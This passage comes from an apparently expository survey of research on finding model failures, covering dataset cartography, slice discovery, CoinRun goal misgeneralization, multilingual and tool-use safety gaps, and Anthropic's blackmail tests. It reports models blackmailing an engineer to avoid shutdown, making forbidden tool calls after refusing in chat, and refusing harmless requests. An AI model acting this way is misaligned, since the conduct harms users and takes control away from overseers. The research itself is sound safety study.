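Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples gave better results than training on the full dataset in all four cases, by 1.6 to 2.2 points, and better results than training on a random third, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. These gains are modest, and the SNLI and MultiNLI figures are less reliable than the other two rows because they are the best of three runs instead of averages. On WinoGrande, models trained on the ambiguous third scored a point lower than those trained on the full dataset on familiar questions, but higher on new ones. That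 is unusual, because models that do worse on familiar test sets generally do worse on new ones as well.

Ambiguous examples alone were not enough. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande, it performed no better than chance, whereas random selections of the same size still worked until they became very small. Replacing a tenth of the 17% selection with easy examples fixed the problem, but replacing more eventually made performance worse. Easy, typical examples apparently give the model a basic grasp of the task, which it needs before it can learn from ambiguous ones.

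The method also helps to find wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande examples, choosing ones that had been easy to learn. After retraining, confidence scores alone could separate the flipped examples from clean ones in a balanced test. The researchers then applied the same rule to the original data and relabelled a sample by hand. In the WinoGrande sample, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous to people, compared with 13% of the others. In the SNLI sample, the figures were 76% and 4%. Overall, the rule flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI. The researchers suggest that WinoGrande had fewer because its makers checked the labels rigorously.

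These are the best off-distribution results for any of the classifier methods, and they show which training examples help a new model cope with unfamiliar data. They do not show whether those examples also indicate where a model will fail, because Swayamdipta and colleagues did not check whether the inputs a model got wrong on the new tests resembled the ambiguous training examples.

### When hard examples waste labels

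If models learn the most from difficult examples, it seems sensible to look for more of them. Active learning does this by using a partly trained model to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. Common methods select examples for which the model's predictions are uncertain, or that lie far from those already labelled.

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight such methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than choosing examples at random, and sometimes did worse. This held for both a small sports dataset with 20 possible answers and one with over 400,000 questions.

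To find out why, the researchers applied cartography to the datasets. In one large collection, VQA-2, 25% to 30% of the examples had low confidence and low variability, meaning the model never learned them. Most of these examples belonged to recognisable types, and wrong labels were too rare to account for so many. Some questions asked the model to read text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"), and others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car's bonnet. A second dataset, GQA, had many questions with several reasonable answers and others that required a long chain of reasoning. The researchers call such groups collective outliers, because their members resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data. All 100 of the hard examples they checked at random belonged to one of these groups.

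Active learning methods kept selecting these questions because the model's uncertainty made them look informative. Labelling more of them didn't help, since the model couldn't learn them. Random selection chose a larger share of questions that the model could learn. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool that scored lowest on the product of confidence and variability, active learning matched random selection with only a half to a third as many labels. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool gave smaller improvements. These results confirm the diagnosis, but filtering the pool this way isn't a practical remedy because drawing the map required labels for the whole pool.

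Labeling these outliers did little to improve the models, but the outliers were very useful for predicting where the models would fail. A model that never learns to answer questions about writing in its training pictures will very probably fail on writing in new ones, although Karamcheti and colleagues did not measure that separately. The models lacked the necessary ability, and more examples of the same kind would not have supplied it. Rarity was not the cause, because the groups made up a quarter or more of the data.

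The later study *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) found that atypical examples can be well worth labelling. The researchers trained two image classifiers on the same pictures, one with standard training and the other with sharpness-aware minimization, a variant designed to make models more robust. They proved, for a simplified network, that the two kinds of training perform about equally well on typical pictures but differently on atypical ones. They therefore measured how atypical an unlabelled picture is by how much the two models' predictions for it differ.

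The task was harder than ordinary active learning because the pool also contained pictures from irrelevant classes. In the version of CIFAR-100 where 40% of the classes were relevant, selecting atypical pictures gave a final accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 66.2% for random selection and 62.1% for selecting the pictures the model was most unsure about. Part of the gain over random selection must come from a step that filters out irrelevant pictures. A second experiment kept that step and varied only how atypical the selected pictures were. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose with atypicality, even though the more atypical selections contained fewer pictures from the relevant classes.

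The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, choosing examples that the model was unsure about worked badly. The atypical pictures that helped in the later study were unusual members of familiar classes, such as kayaks among ships, and the classifier could learn them. The model also misclassified many of them with high confidence. A warning system based on a model's uncertainty would miss such errors. This is worrying for learned values, because a model may lie to a customer without being unsure about anything.

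### Clustering errors to find the groups that fail

Another approach, slice discovery, starts from a trained model's mistakes. It searches labelled examples for groups, called slices, that share a recognisable feature and on which the model does unusually badly. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, and missing an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. Average accuracy does not reveal this problem, and hospital records may not include which X-rays show a drain.

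*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a three-step method for finding groups of similar examples that a classifier gets wrong. First, it computes embeddings with a model trained on pictures and text together, so that a picture of a dog in snow lies close to the phrase "a dog in snow". Next, it clusters the examples by their embedding, correct label and the classifier's prediction. A weight, γ, sets how much the labels and predictions count. With γ at 0, the method would group pictures only by what they look like, and with a very large γ, it would sort them only by type of error. A value in between produces groups that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. Finally, Domino describes what sets each group apart by averaging the group's embeddings, subtracting the average for its most common class, and picking the phrase whose embedding best fits the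 result.

To test Domino, the researchers created 1,235 cases with a known failing group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some groups were rare, making up 1% to 10% of their class in the training data. For others, the researchers gave the model a misleading shortcut, like the chest drain, or added wrong labels. Domino recovered 36% of the known groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the other cases, it may sometimes have found a different group on which the model failed, but a developer relying on it would have missed the known group.

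Rarity was only one of the three causes, which matters for the wider question. The 1,235 cases also cannot show how often rare groups fail, because Eyuboglu and colleagues kept a trained model only if its accuracy on the group was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. They therefore excluded rare groups that the model handled well.

The best method also depended on the cause of the failure. Among the photographs, Domino's clustering was about twice as accurate as the next best method on rare groups and groups with wrong labels. On groups created by a misleading shortcut, sorting the examples by correct label and predicted label worked better. Embeddings from the failing model did nearly 15 points worse than embeddings from a separate model, although the gap shrank for shortcuts. A model that uses chest drains as a shortcut has to represent them, but one that does badly on a rare group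 may never have learned to distinguish it. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that a network's final embeddings hide the examples it memorized.

A group of pictures is of little use until someone works out what they share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slice discovery helps people do that. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 pictures. Some sets came from Domino, some from another method, PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. For each set, the students described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then gathered photographs that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on them, counting the description as correct if accuracy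 was at least 20 points below the average for that object.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The students found the sets from both methods easier to describe, yet about half of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's sets were wrong. Even when a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, it was correct only 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods.

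Johnson and colleagues suggest that because slice discovery looks for errors, it may collect the few pictures of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. The set would then seem to show a weakness the model does not have. The three students who saw each set also often disagreed about what it showed. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets from the two methods, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

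The researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions, because they could not find at least 15 matching photographs for each of the others. The descriptions they dropped probably covered the rarest kinds of picture, which leaves a gap in the study's coverage of rare groups.

More recent tools do more to explain and check the groups. *VISLIX* (2025) has language models summarise the errors in each slice and lets users explore the results interactively. *GH-ESD* (2025) reverses the order of work by first generating hypotheses about where a vision model fails. It then uses a vision-language model to link them to image regions, and tests them statistically. This addresses the weakness that Johnson and colleagues found, because a hypothesis must hold for the whole group, not just for selected errors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable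 Dimensions* (2025) has people choose the relevant characteristics in advance, which can also reveal combinations with no examples.

### Which signals need labelled failures

All these methods use labels. Some need only the labels in the training set, while others also need additional examples on which someone has already marked the model's answers right or wrong. The methods also differ enormously in how much training they require.

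| Signal | Training needed | Labelled examples beyond the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization score | Thousands of runs | None |
| Typicality measures | One model or an ensemble | Only for holdout retraining |
| Dataset cartography | One run | None |
| Influence score | Thousands of runs | Yes |
| Slice discovery | None beyond the model itself | Yes |

Only the signals without a "yes" in the last column could warn a developer before anyone has seen the model fail on new inputs. Of these, the memorization score is most closely linked to failure, and cartography has the best off-distribution results. But no study of either one used it to rank new kinds of input by risk and compared that ranking with a simple baseline, such as the number of training examples in each group. Slice discovery identifies the groups that fail much more directly, but only after some failures have happened.

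These methods are hard to apply directly to a language model. Cartography depends on each example having one correct label, but the internet provider's support assistant could tell a customer about an outage honestly in many ways. A low probability for the reference answer might only mean that the assistant would have phrased it differently. Preference data fit better because each pair has a label.

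Slice discovery would be easier to adapt, because Domino needs only a model's answers. The provider would have to collect conversations, judge whether each reply was honest, and cluster the dishonest ones. This might show, for example, that the assistant lies more often in Portuguese, if the collection included Portuguese conversations.

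## CoinRun: a goal that training levels never told apart

Programs that play games, called agents, reveal more about goals than classifiers do, because they act over many steps and an observer can see where they are heading. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward.

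*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

An agent that runs to the end of every level therefore gets the same reward as one that looks for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

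### Why this was a failure of the goal

The agents that ignored the moved coin still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so their failure was goal misgeneralization, like Gopher's needless question. For comparison, the researchers' slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* give an example of a failure of skill, in which changing the picture's contrast leaves the agent unable to play properly.

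Counting coins alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was clearly visible behind it.

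"Run to the end" could mean several things, such as "keep moving right" or "reach the wall". To find out which, the original researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached one, which fits "keep moving right".

The agent's network also had a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to evaluate the agent's moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, so the critic and the part of the network that chose moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

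*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a formal test to distinguish the two kinds of failure. The test compares a path's probability if the agent is heading for a particular grid square with its probability if each move follows a fixed rule that reacts only to the square ahead. In simulations, a path that headed efficiently for the goal's old position was rated 99.99% likely to be goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it met a memorized route was rated about 7% likely. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is the agent's behaviour.

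### Moving the coin in a few training levels

The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in 0% to 20% of the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that 2% was enough to improve the results greatly, and that higher percentages helped more. The paper plots the failure rates without giving exact figures, but at 2% the agents missed the coin and ran to the end about a third as often as at 0%.

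Shah and colleagues changed the range of positions instead. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. The same did not hold for a maze game in the original paper, in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the agent still relied on location, and it stopped only once the region was quite large. How much variety is enough evidently depends on the task.

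### Why average reward can overlook rare levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a small share of informative levels may have no effect. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle distinguishes "get the coin" from "run to the end", but a level with the coin at the end does not.

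Suppose 1% of training levels have the coin in the middle, and getting it is worth 1 point. One agent always runs to the end without dying and, for simplicity, never touches a coin in the middle. A second agent goes for the coin wherever it is, but dies in 3% of levels of each kind. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's average score.

| Agent | Score, coin at end | Score, coin moved | Average score in training | Highest regret on any level |
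|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes for the coin | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Ordinary training optimizes for the average score, and by that standard the agent with the wrong goal is better unless more than 3% of the levels have a moved coin. If the trainer instead takes half the levels from those where the wrong-goal agent has the highest regret, that agent's average falls to 0.495, while the other agent still averages 0.97.

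Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. Training never finds the best agent, so they assume only that it gets within some margin of the best average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that margin, training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. The theorem does not show how often this will happen.

Their second theorem concerns an agent trained to minimize its highest regret. If the agent comes within the margin of that minimum, it also comes within the margin of the best average score on any mixture of the levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about a level and that the search for high-regret levels covers all of them.

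Picking the levels with the lowest scores works less well because some levels are impossible, for example when walls surround the cheese. An impossible level has the lowest possible score but a regret of 0, since no agent could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting levels by low score in one of their maze games. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the selected levels were impossible, and the agents learned to do almost nothing. Active learning had a similar problem in the study by Karamcheti and colleagues, where it kept choosing questions that the model could not learn to answer.

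### Selecting levels by regret in practice

The experiments used three maze games, each with a pair of easily confused goals. The researchers trained agents with between 0.001% and 10% of levels distinguishing the two goals, and also ran training at 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents on levels that distinguished the goals.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal that usually pays | Share at which ordinary training worked |
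|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the third game, each chest takes one key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so grabbing every key wasted time.

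The simpler of the two regret-based methods keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws new levels from the usual mixture, estimates the current agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. As the agent improves on a level, its regret there falls and other levels replace that one. The second method, ACCEL, also adds copies of stored levels with a wall or the mouse's starting point moved, so one distinguishing level can produce many more.

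Using either method requires knowing the best possible score on a level. The researchers either computed it exactly or used the highest score that any version of the agent had achieved on that level. The second option is more realistic, because most tasks have no formula for the best score.

In Cheese in the Corner, every combination learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

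Regret-based runs took about twice as long because the agent has to play extra levels to estimate regret, but the extra time doesn't explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. This gradually fixed the problem when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but at lower shares the agents still did worse than most regret-based agents had after 200 million steps.

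Most of these tests used levels from the same generator as the rare training levels, so they mainly show what happens when a rare kind of level becomes common. That is a milder change than meeting a new kind. In one harder version, the cheese was always near the corner in the rare training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels. The regret-based methods succeeded in some cases, while ordinary training failed no matter how large the area around the corner was.

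### Where selection by regret failed

Estimating regret from past scores worked poorly in Keys and Chests. With only three chests in the maze, an agent seldom reaches a high score by luck, so the best recorded score is too low and the level seems to have little regret. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse in this game than ordinary training. Because ACCEL can multiply levels, it apparently made the bad estimates more damaging.

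The simpler method can only reuse levels it has already drawn, so it cannot help if none of them is distinguishing. ACCEL could not help either, as long as its alterations left the cheese where it was. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed alterations that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. However, a designer who never thought about the cheese's position might not include such alterations.

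The researchers tested one agent from each set-up on a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions, and some agents that succeeded in most positions still failed in a few. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes a further problem, which arises when some levels have regret that no training can remove. The method keeps selecting those levels, and the agent stops improving on levels where it still could.

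All of this depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. The game awards a point for the cheese wherever it is, so the reward can correct the agent as soon as it visits one of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Training more on those cases would then reinforce the error.

### An example separates particular goals

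A level can distinguish some pairs of goals but not others. A coin in the middle separates "get the coin" from "run to the end", but not "keep moving right" from "reach the wall", because both of those take the agent past the coin to the same place. The permeable wall separates those two goals.

The same holds for the internet provider's support assistant. Suppose its training could have produced either "tell customers the truth" or "tell customers whatever keeps them". The lighthouse keeper's question about satellite links is atypical, but both goals lead to the same answer if admitting ignorance loses no sale. A question about switching to a cheaper plan separates them if the honest reply costs the company money, though it may be one of the most ordinary conversations in the set.

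Ranking CoinRun levels by how odd they look could fail similarly. A level with a rare background and the coin at the end would rank above one with the coin slightly left of the end, even though the first would teach the agent nothing about its goal. None of these studies tried such a ranking, so how badly it would do is unknown. Counting coin positions would find the moved coins at once, but someone who decides to count positions has already guessed what the agent might be getting wrong.

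The share of distinguishing levels isn't enough to predict which goal an agent learns either. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent received the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish less prominent by cutting the six grids to one, and kept the mixture of levels the same. Even ordinary training then became fairly resistant to the wrong goal at small shares of distinguishing levels.

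Sometimes the training data can't determine which of two goals is the right one. In another maze from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the developer wanted them to find lines or yellow things, and no training level had required a choice between the two.

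Selection by regret works without anyone naming the wrong goal in advance, but it requires an agent to test, a trustworthy reward and a way to estimate the best possible score. Someone reviewing fine-tuning data before training has none of these, so they have to think of plausible wrong goals and look for examples where those goals would lead to different behaviour from the intended goal.

Software might help propose the goals. Armstrong, who works at the company Aligned AI, and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to compare CoinRun's training levels with 50 levels where the coin had been moved and no reward information was given. The algorithm produced two candidate goals, which matched "get the coin" and "go to the right". A person then chose between two pictures, one for each goal, and the agent trained a little more on the chosen goal. Afterward, it got the coin in 71.70% of new levels,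 up from 59.13%. But the algorithm had already seen levels where the two goals required different behavior. A developer without such examples would have to imagine them first.

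## Safety training in English chat, tested in other languages and with tools

Finding the gap in CoinRun's levels required guessing what the agent might be getting wrong. Gaps in a language model's safety training can be easier to spot, when a description of the training data is enough to suggest them. Much of the data that teaches models to refuse harmful requests is in English, and until recently much of it was conversation without tools such as email or a payment system. This suggests that a model might refuse less reliably in Yoruba, or when it can send money.

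Refusing harmful requests is a learned value, so tests of these guesses measure values directly.

### Refusal rates across languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Developers rarely publish the mix of languages they train on, so the researchers grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that make up more than 1% of the archive, 78.9% in those between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in those below 0.1%. In the last group, which includes Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba, they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests.

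Even here, the size of the drop depended on the model. Between the best- and worst-represented groups, the refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma and from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found more variation in a broader comparison, *How I Aligned Your Model*. They built variants of 200 harmful requests in English and 59 other languages. The table shows how often eight models gave harmful answers and how often they refused harmless requests worded like the harmful ones.

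| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, other languages | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

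Testing only in English would have made Olmo look almost perfectly safe. But Llama gave harmful answers more often in English than in the other languages, and Qwen did well in every language without refusing many harmless requests. The smaller gaps are uncertain because another language model scored the answers. The researchers had two alternative judges rescore a sample, and one judge's scores showed Apertus 8B as slightly safer in translation than in English.

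The strongest recent models show little or no safety gap between English and the other languages tested. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on the same prompts in four languages, with 1 as the safest score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and overall. The other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower overall than in English, which understates the gap because the overall score includes English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human ratings, also found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, by an amount that depended on the type of harm.

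### Share of the data or skill in the language?

Safety data lean towards English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit by the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, examined 21 resources covering Hausa, Swahili and French. The gaps only partly matched how much material each language has overall. The resources had no examples about self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili, and a total count of Swahili examples would not reveal this.

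These figures describe public datasets, not what a particular company used. A language's share of web text is a poor substitute for the company's own figures, because it also affects how well a model handles the language. The pattern that Aziz and colleagues found could arise because the models were trained on few refusals in Yoruba or because they handle Yoruba poorly.

To test the second explanation, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in the ten best represented languages, then measured it in the others. It still separated the two kinds of request well, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the models seldom refused. The signal was weaker overall in the least represented languages, and artificially strengthening it restored many refusals. So in many of these failures, the models represented the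 request as harmful but still answered it.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared safety with skill in ten models and ten widely used languages. Models with higher scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test gave fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 once the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, so a model was no more likely to give harmful answers in a language where its knowledge score was unusually low. Average knowledge scores were almost the same in Turkish (84.5%) and Korean (84.4%), but the models gave harmful answers to 39.1% of the Turkish requests and 52.8% of the Korean ones. The requests were disguised and specific to each country, so some of that difference may come from the country rather than the language.

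General skill therefore predicts the gap poorly, but the share of safety data may not predict it much better. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on this, because they controlled the data. They took two Llama models that other developers had altered to stop refusing requests, and retrained them with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal. Each language in a training mix contributed 2,889 pairs. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers in the six of their 12 languages with fewer resources: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

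| Languages in the safety data | Pairs | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 58.99% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.29% | 9.06% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 17,334 | 3.85% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.89% | 2.86% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 5.98% | 0.77% |

The mix covering all 12 languages worked best by a wide margin for the larger model but was the worst of the four for the smaller one. The mixes with more languages also contained far more pairs, so the larger model's improvement may be partly due to the amount of data.

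When the safety data was only in English, the larger model's rate of harmful answers in the other 11 languages ranged from 0.21% in Spanish to 19.80% in Slovenian. It was much lower in Polish (2.12%) than in Slovak (13.54%). Because none of these languages appeared in the safety data, a developer who knew only its make-up could not have ranked them by risk.

A language's share of web text can also be a poor guide to how safely a model answers in it. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to 24.4% of requests in Greek and 16.8% in Yoruba, although Yoruba has a much smaller share of web text. The Yoruba rate may be lower partly because the model writes Yoruba poorly, since a garbled answer to a harmful request may do no harm.

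None of these studies counted the safety examples a model had seen in each language and tested whether those counts predicted its failures better than its skill in the language did. For most models, only the developer could do this. The makers of Olmo and Apertus publish their training data, so outsiders could try it with those two families.

### Refusals in languages absent from the safety data

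The English-only results also show how far refusal can spread to other languages. Even in the larger model, training on under 3,000 English pairs cut the rate of harmful answers in the six less well-resourced languages from 68.69% to 9.06%. However, the retraining may have revived behaviour the models had learned earlier, since removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily erase everything that produced them.

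Neuwinger and colleagues tested transfer in models that still had their original safety training. They trained three models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then tested them in 16 languages that the new data did not include.

| Model | 43 trained languages besides English, before → after | 16 absent languages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
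| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

After training, results in the languages left out of training were at most 1.2 percentage points worse than in the languages included. A developer who expected more failures in the left-out languages would have been right, but the difference was too small to matter much.

A model can also lower its rate of harmful answers by refusing more requests of every kind. This explains some of Olmo's improvement, because outside English it refused 19.8% of harmless requests after training, up from 2.7%. It can't explain the results for Apertus, which refused fewer harmless requests after training (6.3%, down from 10.3%). It also can't explain much of the results for Llama, whose refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. The exact rates are uncertain because human raters agreed with only 65%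 of the "harmless" labels.

Including a language in the training data did not guarantee safer answers in it either. Amharic was included, yet Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Measurements in Amharic seem unreliable, though, because two tests of the original Apertus 8B gave harmful-answer rates of 4.9% and 31.8%.

Researchers disagree about why refusal transfers across languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026) describes training only the parts of a model that appear to handle safety in several languages. Training those parts on English examples alone also made the models safer in other languages, including some that were not used to choose which parts to train. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that requests in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns that mark harm in English, but its evidence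 is correlational. The two findings may be compatible. If models share one signal for harm across languages and it is weaker in some, as Aziz and colleagues found, strengthening it in English could make models safer in every language without removing the differences between languages.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

A model that can use tools can write to the user and also make tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out. Suppose the internet provider's support assistant refuses to tell a caller where another customer lives. If it can search the customer database, it must also decline to run the search, and its training conversations may never have included that choice.

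In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, some for plain chat and some for a model with tools. For each model, they counted how many of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call when tools were available. Fixed rules flagged forbidden calls, such as those that left a required approval blank. In a third of the trials, the instructions included safety reminders.

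| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, forbidden call with tools | Same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The rules wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless trials. Command R's low figure is not very reassuring, because it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden.

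All five models refused less often with tools than in chat, consistent with the guess that refusals might not carry over. Neither a model's size nor its refusal rate in chat predicted the size of this gap. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, yet Qwen's gap was more than twice as large. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the gaps with the number of tool-use examples in each model's safety training. They also reworded the requests to mention particular tools, so wording may account for some of the difference.

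They found that a pattern of activity inside the models associated with refusal was weaker before forbidden calls and predicted those calls with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the forbidden calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The signal has to be measured in a trained model as it handles a request, so it could support monitoring but would not help anyone who has only the training data.

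A model can refuse in writing while making the forbidden tool call in the same response. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that all of them sometimes did this. With safety instructions in place, it still happened 219 times.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a detailed account of such a gap in its own training. In 2025 it tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas that it calls agentic misalignment tests. In one, a model has access to a company's email, including messages showing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, tried to blackmail the engineer.

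In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had bad side effects, or the safety training had gaps. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data on being helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat that included no agentic tool use. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

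Anthropic named the lack of tool-use examples after seeing the failures. Its researchers had full access to the training data, yet they write that the cause of the behaviour was unclear at first. Anyone could have listed "no tool use" as a gap beforehand, but the account describes no earlier prediction that this particular gap would lead to blackmail.

The evidence against the other two causes is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which suggests that this stage wasn't the source. But they trained only on tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about side effects from training for other skills.

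### The data that fixed it

Kutasov and colleagues first tried adding examples of the missing situations. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a dilemma much like those in the tests and behaved well. Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%, which suggests that missing situations were not the whole problem.

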